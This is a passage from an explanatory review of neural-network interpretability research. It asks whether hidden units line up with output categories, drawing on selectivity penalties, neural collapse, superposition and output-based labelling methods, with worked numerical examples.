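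Ranadive and colleagues also removed units from the networks at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the networks' first three stages, this did more damage early in training than later, although the trend was unclear in the second stage. Removing units in random order did about the same damage throughout training, and always more than removing the most selective units first. Selective units in these stages were therefore more important early in training than later, but they were never the most important units. In the last stage, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training.

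They then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three stages at different times. With α at −20, the timing made a large difference:

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|
| From the start, without stopping | Clearly lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From the end of the first epoch onwards | About the same |
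| From the end of the fifth epoch onwards | Almost the same |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units are critical to learning in the first epoch. "Critical" seems too strong, because a network trained for four epochs with a penalty that suppressed selective units caught up once the penalty stopped. Only a penalty applied throughout training caused lasting harm.

It is also unclear whether the lack of selective units caused the harm. Accuracy also fell when Ranadive and colleagues rewarded selectivity, whether for the first four epochs or only the first. Both penalising and rewarding selectivity made the networks predict a few categories too often in the early epochs. Interfering with a network in any way during the first epoch may harm it. Penalising an unrelated property over the same period would test whether the harm is specific to selectivity.

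This result is compatible with the earlier one. Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start, but the values of α that left accuracy unharmed were much closer to zero. At α = −1, ResNet-50 did about as well as without a penalty, and a clear difference between applying the penalty immediately and waiting five epochs appeared only at −5 or lower. The two sets of values aren't strictly comparable, because one penalty covered all the hidden layers and the other only three stages. Together, the experiments suggest that networks can learn with much less selectivity than they normally have, but that suppressing nearly all of it from the start impairs learning.

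Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network as vestiges of the first epochs. If they are right, some labels in a reordered network reflect what was briefly useful early in training. This could help explain why a unit's selectivity predicts so poorly how much damage removing it will do. But this is only an interpretation, and it doesn't apply to the network's last stage, where selectivity stays high and still matters.

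### Filters that specialise during training

Other researchers have designed training methods to produce selective units, because such units are easier to interpret. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. Their method did not require anyone to label the parts in the images.

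The method gives each filter a category by the highest-mean rule, using the sum of the activations in its feature map. It then adds a loss for the filter, which works as follows:

1. Define a template for every position in the feature map. A template has its highest value at that position, falls to zero a quarter of the map's width away, and is negative further out.
2. Define one more template that is negative everywhere, for images without the part.
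3. For an image from the filter's own category, push the feature map towards the template centred on its strongest activation.
4. For any other image, push the map towards the negative template, which means towards silence.

This method uses during training the same rule that other work uses to label units after training. A filter that is slightly more active for cats than for dogs gets the label "cat", and the loss then widens the gap. A small initial lead, which would make a label unreliable in an ordinary network, could therefore determine which category the filter ends up preferring.

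Accuracy depended on the task. When the networks had to tell one kind of animal from everything else, those with specialised filters were 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. When they had to choose among six animals, they were more accurate:

| Network | Ordinary | With specialised filters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 81.93% | 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 78.15% | 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 89.71% | 91.60% |

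Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear roles early on makes the rest of training easier. But their networks also had an extra convolutional layer and a mask that removed activity far from each feature map's peak. The ordinary networks had neither, so the gain may not come from category preferences at all.

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a longer account of the method, measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the animal's head varies from image to image. Lower values mean that the filter follows the same part more consistently. In AlexNet, the average was 0.136 with an ordinary extra layer, 0.089 with the mask but no filter loss, and 0.088 with both. The other three networks gave similar results. The mask without the filter loss therefore gave nearly all the improvement on this measure. Each network recognised only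 one kind of animal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loss contributes to dividing filters among categories.

The same work also used single filters as bird detectors, labelling an image as a bird if the filter's highest activation exceeded the best threshold. On average, the specialised filters were more accurate than ordinary ones. So training can make units better detectors, at least when birds are the only category to detect.

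### Gates for each category

Assigning every filter to one category becomes impractical when there are many categories. A ResNet18 for ImageNet has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer and 1,000 categories to recognise, so some filters have to serve more than one category. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lets the network learn which categories should share filters.

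The method adds a table of gates, with a row for each category and a column for each filter. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1. In some epochs, the network multiplies each filter's activations by its gate for the image's correct category before computing the output scores. If three filters have activations of 2, 3 and 1 for a photograph of a cat, and their gates for cats are 1, 0 and 0.4, the output layer receives 2, 0 and 0.4. The second filter can't help to recognise cats in these epochs, so the network must learn to recognise them using the other filters.

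Training adjusts the gates along with the weights, to minimise

classification error without gates + λ₁ × classification error with gates + λ₂ × penalty for too many open gates

At least one gate in every column has to be 1, so each filter keeps at least one category. Liang and colleagues found that training with and without gates in separate epochs worked slightly better than combining the two at every step. For CIFAR-10, they used the gates in one epoch out of three. The finished network doesn't use the gates, because choosing a row requires the correct category.

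On CIFAR-10, the method reached 91.92% accuracy, compared with 91.69% for normal training. On ImageNet, it reached 67.84%, almost two points below the 69.76% for normal training. That loss is modest, but it contradicts Liang and colleagues' claim that their filters come without any sacrifice in accuracy.

The researchers measured how specific the filters were by taking each filter's highest mutual information with any one category and averaging these values over the layer. For CIFAR-10, the average was 0.160 with the gates and 0.112 without them. A perfect detector of one category in ten would score about 0.33 on this scale, which uses natural logarithms, so filters trained with gates averaged about half the perfect score.

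Liang and colleagues also removed every filter whose gate for planes was above 0.5 from their gated network, which could then no longer recognise planes. When they removed the 10% of filters most active for planes from a normally trained network, it still could. In the gated network, the filters' preferences match the effect of removing them because training stopped the other filters from learning to identify the same category.

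Several differences may explain why this method does so little harm when Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity was so harmful. Liang and colleagues used gates only in the last convolutional layer, close to the output, where selectivity is most useful. The gates also have to keep the classification error low, so a filter's preference has to help the network recognise something, and similar categories can share filters. Rewarding a high selectivity index provides none of these safeguards. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same network, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

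### When the label is part of the design

Some methods go further by letting researchers choose in advance where a network will learn something. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the researcher controls which weights each training image can change. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, reserving parts of the network for chosen digits. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) also assigns every unit a category before training starts.

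Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in 2023, gives units positions in space and penalises long connections. Units that work together then tend to end up near each other. Because the penalty doesn't use categories, any category groups that appear are a result of training rather than a requirement built into it. A unit's position also has some meaning, unlike in an ordinary feedforward layer.

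In a network with reserved or gated units, a unit's preferred category partly reflects the network's design. Liang and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks with fixed gates that gave each category six filters of its own and left four for all categories to share. Sorting the gated layer's filters by preferred category should produce ten equal groups, but the researchers chose those groups before training, so the result would not show how an ordinary network divides its filters.

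Such networks are still useful for testing the labelling methods, because the intended answer is known. Liang and colleagues compared the gates their network had learned with the mutual information between each filter and each category, and the strongest filter-category pairs were nearly the same by both measures. One could test the highest-mean rule in the same way, by labelling the filters from their activations alone and counting how many labels agree with the gates.

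## When do hidden units line up with categories?

Hidden units are most likely to line up with output categories in the last hidden layer of a ReLU network, if that layer has at least as many units as there are categories and training continues long after the network gets every training image right. Under some further assumptions, each unit in such a layer provably responds to only one category. Most hidden layers don't meet these conditions, and there is no reason to expect any alignment in a layer without an activation function.

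### Rotating a linear layer

Suppose a hidden layer has no activation function, so that h = Wx and the next layer computes s = Vh. Let R be a rotation matrix, which Rᵀ undoes. Replacing W with RW and V with VRᵀ gives

s′ = VRᵀRWx = VWx = s

This is the same calculation as for reordering a layer, except that a rotation mixes the units instead of moving them. Here is a 45-degree rotation of two units in a network with two categories:

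| Unit | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 0 |
| Second unit | 0 | 1 |
| (first + second) / √2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (second − first) / √2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Before the rotation, one unit corresponds to A and the other to B. Afterwards, the first unit has no preferred category, and the second responds equally strongly to both but with opposite signs. The classifier still gives the same answers, so the category labels given to units in a linear layer reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

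An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. If the layer applies ReLU after the rotation, the means for A change from 0.71 and −0.71 to 0.71 and 0. Rotating these back gives 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, so the network can no longer recognise an A. The only linear changes that can still be reversed after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers, and neither affects a unit's preferred category. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a layer as having a "privileged basis" if its design encourages features to line up with single units.

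This may help explain two results described earlier. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, deleting a real unit usually did more concentrated damage than deleting a random mixture of units. In BERT's last layer, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions about as often as in units, which in that layer are sums with no activation function applied.

An activation function makes the units' axes special, but it doesn't determine what the units respond to. That depends on training.

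### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a classifier gets every training image right, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this final phase in three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST and ImageNet. They trained 480 networks for 300 or 350 epochs each and analysed the most accurate one for each combination. In the last hidden layer, they found a pattern that they call neural collapse:

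- The activations for all training images of a category shrink towards the category's mean.
- After subtracting the average of all the category means, the means have equal lengths and are equally far apart. With K categories, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- The weights to each output become proportional to that category's centred mean.
- The network chooses the category whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

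Here a category's mean is the list of every unit's mean activation for that category. For ten digits, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

It might seem that ten equally spaced categories would each get their own units, but rotating a set of means doesn't change their lengths or angles. Papyan and colleagues' definition explicitly allows any rotation. Both of these invented layers, with three units and three categories, show perfect neural collapse:

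| Category | Units' means in the first layer | Units' means in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The average of the three means is 1/3 for every unit in the first layer and 2/3 for every unit in the second. After subtracting these averages, each mean in the second layer is the negative of the corresponding mean in the first, so the lengths and angles match. But each unit in the first layer responds to one category, while each unit in the second is inactive for one category and equally active for the other two, so it has no preferred category. A ReLU layer could produce either set of means, since all the values before subtraction are at least zero.

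### When the means are at right angles

The two layers differ before centring. In the first, the means are orthogonal, which means that they are at right angles and multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. In the second, the same calculation gives 1. If the means are orthogonal and contain no negative numbers, every unit must belong to at most one category. For any two categories j and k:

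1. The sum over all units u of μᵤ(j) × μᵤ(k) is zero, and no term in it is negative, so every term is zero.
2. Each unit therefore has a mean of zero for j or for k, and since this holds for every pair, no unit has a positive mean for two categories.

ReLU activations are never negative, so a mean of zero also implies that the unit is silent for every image in that category. Every live unit then has a selectivity index of 1 and gives no false alarms on the images used to compute the means. It could still miss some images in its own category, unless neural collapse has made their activations identical.

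The proof doesn't determine how many units each category gets. Four units with a mean of 0.5 give a category's mean vector the same length as one unit with a mean of 1, so even a perfectly collapsed layer can have groups of very different sizes.

The proof requires both conditions. The rotated units in the first table have orthogonal means for A and B, but one of the numbers is negative and the units are mixed. The proof also doesn't cover the ELU layers in Pardo's digit classifier, because ELU outputs can be negative.

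Nearly orthogonal means also don't guarantee much about individual units. Suppose every digit has 20 units that respond only to it, with a mean of 1, and one more unit has a mean of 1 for all ten digits. The cosine between any two digits' mean vectors is then 1/21, or about 0.05, even though the extra unit is completely unselective.

### Deriving orthogonal means

Most derivations use the unconstrained features model, which ignores every layer before the last hidden one. The model assumes that a large network can produce almost any activations, so it treats the last hidden layer's activations for each image as free variables. The derivations then find the activations and output weights that minimise the loss.

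Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, solved this for the squared error between the output scores and targets of 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. They assumed equal numbers of images per category, at least as many units as categories, no biases in the output layer, and mild penalties on large weights and activations. Under these assumptions, the means in every best solution are orthogonal and equal in length. But this version has no ReLU, so the means can contain negative numbers and the layer can still rotate.

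Tirer and Bruna then added another layer of weights followed by ReLU, and again derived orthogonal means, this time without negative numbers. These means are enough for the proof above, but the derivation assumes that applying ReLU doesn't change the sum of the activation table's singular values, a measure of the table's size. They didn't prove that this always holds, but it did in all their numerical experiments.

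In the version without ReLU, the means are already centred, as in neural collapse, if training can set the output biases without a penalty. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that centred and orthogonal means are shifted copies of each other. Once the penalty on the biases is strong enough, the centred means begin to shift, and they approach orthogonality as the penalty grows without limit. Massion and colleagues explain that the bias compensates for coded answers that don't average zero.

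Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct category. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives orthogonal category means for this loss, assuming non-negative activations, no biases, and at least as many units as categories. The means are still orthogonal when some categories have more training images than others, but their lengths differ. If a category is too rare for the chosen penalties, its mean becomes zero and it gets no units.

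*Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (Kini, Vakilian and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar result for a loss that pulls activations from the same category together and pushes those from different categories apart. When activations are non-negative, the solutions that minimize this loss have orthogonal category means, whether or not the categories are equally common.

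These derivations describe the best possible solution but not how training reaches it. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, analyzed the training of a network with one hidden layer and real inputs. They assumed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and very small starting weights. They also assumed that any two images of the same category are positively correlated and any two of different categories are negatively correlated.

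Early in training, each unit's weights stay small but turn towards the average image of one category. Min and colleagues proved that, from some point on, each unit is active for every training image of that category and inactive for all the others. With two categories, some units may instead become inactive for every image.

For more than two categories, though, Min and colleagues' proof requires every unit to start out leaning clearly towards one category. They regard this as a limitation. It comes close to assigning the units in advance, so the proof doesn't explain how units would divide among ten digits from an ordinary random start. They also tested the theory on the digits 0, 1 and 2, which roughly satisfy the condition on correlations once the average image is subtracted from each image. The trained network's activations matched the predicted pattern. All ten digits would probably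 fit less well, because many 4s and 9s overlap.

### Are the means orthogonal in real networks?

Dang and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on unbalanced subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. During training, the angles and lengths of the category means approached the predicted values. These results are good evidence that deep networks can learn orthogonal means, but the researchers set up the training to imitate the model, with a penalty on the last hidden layer's activations. Kini and colleagues report that experiments with several network designs also supported their prediction, and that adding the final ReLU didn't reduce test accuracy.

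Papyan and colleagues centred the means before measuring them, so their results don't settle the question for ordinary training. The clean and mixed layers in the example above would give identical results after centring. The curves that Tirer and Bruna plotted for a ResNet18 trained on MNIST have the same limitation. Checking for orthogonality requires the cosines between the uncentred means, which can be computed from the same table as the preferred categories.

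AlexNet's last hidden layer is clearly not in this state, because the near-ties between categories that Gale and colleagues found there couldn't occur if the means were orthogonal. But AlexNet correctly classified only a little over half of the photographs they used, so it never reached the phase of training in which neural collapse appears.

Collapse on the training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse did not carry over to test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and describes settings where more collapse in training accompanied worse test performance. A layer sorted by its responses to training images may therefore look more neatly divided by category than it would on new images.

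### More features than units

A layer can't have more orthogonal category means than units, so when categories outnumber units, not every category can have a clean unit of its own. For example, in the ResNet18 that Liang and colleagues trained on ImageNet, at least 488 of the 1,000 categories can't have their own filter.

Even a network that classifies ten digits may need to represent more than ten features, such as curves, loops and strokes in many positions. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies how small networks can store more features than they have units, which it calls superposition. One arrangement it describes is a pentagon, in which five features share two linear hidden units and each feature's direction is 72 degrees from the next. When only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1, onto the two neighbouring directions 0.31, and onto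 the other two −0.81. If the output layer subtracts 0.31 from each and applies ReLU, only the correct feature remains, with a value of 0.69.

The trick fails when two features that aren't neighbours are both present, because they cancel each other out and the output layer produces the one between them instead. Sharing units therefore causes few errors only if the features rarely appear in the same input. It also prevents the units' labels from covering every feature, because two units can have at most two labels between them, which leaves three of the five features without one.

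These toy networks can form both units with one meaning and units with several, and the switch to superposition is abrupt. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but superposition could explain some of the units with unrelated preferences in AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

### Changes with depth

Category preferences tend to get stronger towards the output, as they did in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. However, the clothing network of Meyes and colleagues had some selective units in its early layers. The trend makes sense because the last hidden layer has to supply one score per category.

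Neural collapse follows a similar course. In Tirer and Bruna's ResNet18, the spread within each category, relative to the distance between categories, shrank steadily from layer to layer, and the full pattern of collapse appeared only in the deepest layer. A linear version of their model wrongly predicted that two successive layers would collapse together. Adding ReLU between them made the layers behave differently, as they do in the real network.

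These results are about how images cluster rather than what single units prefer, but they suggest that the columns in a reordered network should get cleaner towards the output. Pardo's drawings can't confirm this, because each layer has its own brightness scale.

### Units that recur in large models

If some units represent only one feature and others represent several, the units that represent only one should be easier to find again in a separately trained network. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this in much larger models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same inputs through two models and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. They kept a pair only if each unit was the other's closest match, and called these units Rosetta Neurons.

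The language models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models about 80 million to 5 billion. The number of recurring units followed

number of recurring units = c × (total number of units)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has only three to five times as many recurring ones, and their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

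A larger model can also have more accidental matches, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks with three random initializations. They found very few matches and no consistent growth with size. In trained models, the growth with size also disappeared when the inputs no longer corresponded.

They explain the growth as a competition for units. In their model, a feature's importance is proportional to r^(−β), where r is the feature's rank and β is greater than 1. The network has a limited budget for separating features, proportional to its number of units N. Making a feature cleaner brings less and less benefit, so the best allocation isolates the most important features and leaves the rest mixed. The number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β). Assuming that β is greater than 1 guarantees an exponent below 1, so the observed exponent is weak evidence for the explanation.

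A better test is the model's second prediction, that recurring units become more selective as networks grow while the others don't. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly a unit's outgoing weights were concentrated on a few words or word pieces. This concentration increased with model size in the recurring units and stayed near zero in the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether the images shared a single coherent feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for recurring units and fell for the others. Both measures are rough, and the second has the usual weakness of looking only at a unit's strongest responses.

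These results concern selectivity for features, not for output categories. Some of the vision models were trained on captions or without labels, and a language model's outputs are the possible next pieces of text. So the results don't show that larger classifiers have more units per category, or that recurring units in a classifier have clearer category labels.

Some recurring units match categories that people use. Dravid and colleagues used one such unit, which responded to JavaScript in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-recurring unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random.

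## Should a unit be labelled by what excites it or by what it does to the output?

A unit should be labelled both by what excites it and by what it does to the output, because the first doesn't determine the second. Its preferred category describes when it is active, while its outgoing weights describe which answers its activity makes more or less likely. In the last hidden layer of a classifier, training tends to make the two labels match. Elsewhere they can be opposites. For example, some units in language models are especially active when the next word is a year, but they make a year less likely.

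### One unit with two labels

Unit u6 from the six-unit table has means of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for A, B and C. Suppose it is in the last hidden layer and has outgoing weights of −1.0, 0.3 and 0.4:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.7 |
| Outgoing weight | −1.0 | 0.3 | **0.4** |
| Outgoing weight after centring | −0.9 | 0.4 | **0.5** |
| Amount added to the score on a typical B input | −0.80 | 0.24 | **0.32** |

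Labelling u6 by its highest mean gives B, and labelling it by its highest outgoing weight gives C. Neither label captures the unit's largest effect, which is to lower the score for A.

Centring means subtracting the average of a unit's outgoing weights from each of them. It is necessary because most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of k = exp(score of k) / the sum over all categories j of exp(score of j)

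Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. If u6's weights were 1.0, 2.3 and 2.4, the unit would seem to raise A as well, but the classifier would give the same answers. Both sets of weights become −0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 after centring. Centring never changes which weight is highest, but it matters when comparing units. A unit with weights of 5, 5 and 5 would top a list of units that raise A, although it has no effect on any probability.

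On a typical B input, u6 multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(1.04), or about 2.8. It also multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(0.08), or about 1.08. So the unit is useful for recognising a B because it helps to exclude A, even though it slightly favours C over B.

### Why the labels often match

When a classifier trains on an image with the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the weight from a hidden unit to the output for k by

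step size × the unit's activation × (target − probability of k)

The target is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Suppose that training has just begun, that the categories are equally common, and that the network gives them all the same probability. Averaged over the images, the change is then proportional to

μᵤ(k) − the average of unit u's category means

The weight to the preferred category therefore rises most. The two labels also match in a last hidden layer that has reached neural collapse, because the weights to each output are then proportional to that category's centred mean activation.

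Between these extremes, images the network already classifies confidently hardly change the weights, so a unit's weights come to depend on the mistakes the other units leave uncorrected. If the rest of the network favours B over C too often, lowering u6's weight to B helps correct this. After centring, u6's means are −0.43, 0.27 and 0.17. Like its weights, these set A apart, but they rank B and C in the opposite order. Based on the training rule, mismatches should be most common in near-ties like this one. Anyone with a trained classifier could check this prediction by counting the units whose two labels agree.

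### Multiplying the weight by the activation

A large outgoing weight has little effect if the unit is nearly silent, and a very active unit has little effect if its weights are small. Sanger's contribution analysis, from 1989, therefore combines the two. As Shultz and Elman explain in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, a unit's contribution to an output is

activation × outgoing weight × sign of the target

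The sign is positive if the output should be high for that input and negative if it should be low, so a positive contribution always pushes the output towards the right answer. On a typical B input, u6 contributes +0.80 to output A, +0.24 to output B and −0.32 to output C. The product also works for ELU units. If one has an activation of −0.9 and a weight of −1.0 to A, it raises the score for A by 0.9.

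Sanger tested the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. He recorded the contribution of every hidden unit to every output for every input, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns of variation that account for most of the differences. Running the analysis on one output shows which hidden units jointly produce it, and running it on one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit contributes to.

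Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units as they learn and connect every unit directly to the outputs. In one task, the network received two numbers between 0 and 1 and had to report whether exactly one was above 0.5. The three networks they trained on this task recruited different numbers of hidden units and divided the task among them differently, but in every network two components of the contributions sorted the 100 inputs into the same four groups of 25. Networks trained to compare a sum with another number were just as consistent. Their contributions separated "greater than", "less than" and "equal to", and the hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal.

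Including the sign of the target puts the right answer into the data, so some of this is less impressive than it looks. Even a constant input, which carries no information, would have positive contributions for one answer and negative contributions for the other. Shultz and Elman had a related problem when they trained networks to distinguish two interlocking spirals. Each point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, and the contributions for the two points looked alike although they belong to different categories. In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) later analysed contributions without the sign.

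### Hidden units that can take either label

A small physics network shows why it is risky to look at only the activation or only the weight. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. At low temperatures most spins line up, in either direction, and the grid is ferromagnetic. At high temperatures they point at random, and it is paramagnetic. Alamino (2024), in *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, trained a network with two sigmoid hidden units to tell these phases apart. In one trained copy, the output unit computed the probability of a ferromagnetic grid by applying the sigmoid function to

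−26.7 × unit 1 + 27.8 × unit 2 + 13.0

With the activations rounded to 0 or 1, the network works like this:

| Spins | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly up | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | Ferromagnetic |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | −13.7 | Paramagnetic |
| Mostly down | 1 | 1 | 14.1 | Ferromagnetic |

Unit 1 picks out grids with most spins up by being inactive for them. It is active for all the mixed grids but only some of the ferromagnetic ones, so its preferred category is paramagnetic. When Alamino repeated the training, each hidden unit could end up either active or inactive for the grids it picked out, and all four combinations were equally likely. The output layer always corrected for the difference.

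The reason is a symmetry of the sigmoid function. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from h to 1 − h. Every answer stays the same if the sign of its outgoing weight is also reversed and the old weight is added to the output's bias. For unit 1, the outgoing weight becomes 26.7 and the output's bias becomes −13.7. Its preferred category is now ferromagnetic, and its outgoing weight also pushes the output towards that answer, so both labels have changed even though the network behaves identically. But the unit still adds 26.7 more to the sum for a grid with most spins up than for any other grid. This difference is therefore a safer description than either label. ReLU units can't be reversed this way.

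### Influence in deeper layers

Units in earlier layers have no direct weights to the outputs, so their effect depends on the units in between. In a ReLU network, one can find a unit's effect on an output by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the products, counting only paths on which every unit in between is active. Dai and colleagues do not apply this condition to their class pathways. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 to each of two later units, p and q, whose weights to the output for category A are 0.5 and −0.5. The unit raises the output for A when only p is active, lowers it when only q is active, and has no effect when both are active.

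The sum over active paths is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the unit's activation changes. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average it over a chosen set of images:

influence of unit j = the average over the images of ∂f/∂hⱼ

Here f can be the probability of one category or the difference between the probabilities of two. When f was the difference between sports car and convertible, the most influential feature map in one layer of VGG-16 usually responded to the top of the car, where the two kinds of car differ. Because f depends on probabilities, adding the same amount to all of a unit's outgoing weights does not change the result.

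Leino and colleagues tested whether influence identifies the units that matter for a category. They took the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units, kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on one category, and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they chose units by their average activation for the category. The table gives the share of the category's images that each version recognised:

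| Category | Whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

As few as 1% of the units, chosen by their influence on the output, could match the whole network. Units chosen by activation matched it only when at least half were kept, and with only about 1% the network recognised nothing in the category. None of the versions gave false alarms.

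This is the most direct evidence that what a unit does to the output is a better guide than what excites it, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to preferred categories. A unit that is very active for every image ranks high on average activation for pelicans, even if pelicans aren't its preferred category. Ranking units by how far their mean activation for pelicans exceeds their means for other categories would be a fairer test. Leino and colleagues also tried many different numbers of units and reported the best result for each method, which probably makes both methods look better than they would on new images.

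Influence measures how the output would change if a unit became slightly more active, but it does not account for whether the unit is active. A unit with a large weight to "3" strongly influences the score for "3" even if its activation stays close to zero for every 3. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, as in contribution analysis, avoids this problem.

### A category with no units of its own

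*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. He had trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST images into two categories by a secret rule, which the researchers had to find. An image is "true" if it closely resembles one particular handwritten 1 or the same image with light and dark reversed, and "false" otherwise.

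The network has a layer of 200 units just before the output. About 48 of them detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. Every useful unit pushes the output towards "true", and the network outputs "false" when neither group is active enough. Sorting this layer by effect would therefore give one block of about 79 units for "true" and none for "false", although the network recognises both categories. Block size would be a misleading measure of how well the network recognises a category.

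In the same layer, a label based only on effect would merge the two groups, which push towards the same answer but respond to opposite images. Switching off the 48 units reduces accuracy to chance on images that resemble the 1 but hardly affects accuracy on images that resemble its negative. Switching off the 31 does the reverse.

### Separate directions for each output

Pearce and colleagues avoid labelling units at all. They use a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying ReLU to one. If unit a has the weight lists wₐ and vₐ, and Pₖₐ is its outgoing weight to output k, the score for k is

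sₖ = the sum over a of Pₖₐ (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x)

All the hidden units' effects on k can be collected in a single symmetric matrix Qₖ, so that sₖ = xᵀQₖx. Splitting this matrix into its eigenvectors gives

sₖ = the sum over i of λᵢ (dᵢ · x)²

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's input, and λᵢ determines how strongly that direction raises or lowers the score. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one hidden unit that computes x₁x₂, with an outgoing weight of 1. Then

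x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The score rises along the direction in which the inputs agree and falls along the direction in which they differ. The formula is exact, and renumbering or rescaling the hidden units does not change it. Every output has its own set of directions, so a unit that contributes to several categories need not be assigned to just one.

In a digit classifier of this kind, only a small fraction of the directions mattered, and keeping just a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The two strongest positive directions for 5 responded to its top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to its lower part. Negative directions responded to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve in the top right. The strongest directions were similar across networks with different random starts (cosine similarity 0.8 to 0.9). To check whether the directions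 affect the answers, Pearce and colleagues used those for 3 to compute patterns that they added to images. These patterns caused more errors than shuffled versions did, including more images misread as 3.

They also trained a bilinear network on the task from Casper's puzzle and decomposed the difference between its two output scores into directions. One direction, which looked like the target 1, had a large positive λ, and the others had λ close to zero. Because the formula squares the match, an image scores highly if it resembles either the 1 or its negative, so this one direction does what both groups of units did in the original network.

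The method doesn't work on ReLU or ELU networks, including Casper's original one. Softmax causes the same difficulty here as it does for outgoing weights, because adding the same matrix to every output's Q changes the directions but not the probabilities. Taking the difference between two outputs, as Pearce and colleagues did for the puzzle, removes this ambiguity. In deeper networks, you also have to know which of a layer's output directions are meaningful, and Pearce and colleagues warn that a direction can still have several meanings.

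### Tokens as output categories

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so each of them is in effect an output category. A hidden unit has no separate weight for every token. In the smallest GPT-2, it has a list of 768 outgoing weights, v, which the network multiplies by the unit's activation and adds to a running list that passes through all the layers. At the end, the network compares the running list with a list for each token, e. The unit's direct effect on a token's score is therefore

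activation × (e · v)

Ranking the tokens by e · v labels the unit by its output. This works in any layer if one ignores what later layers do with the unit's contribution.

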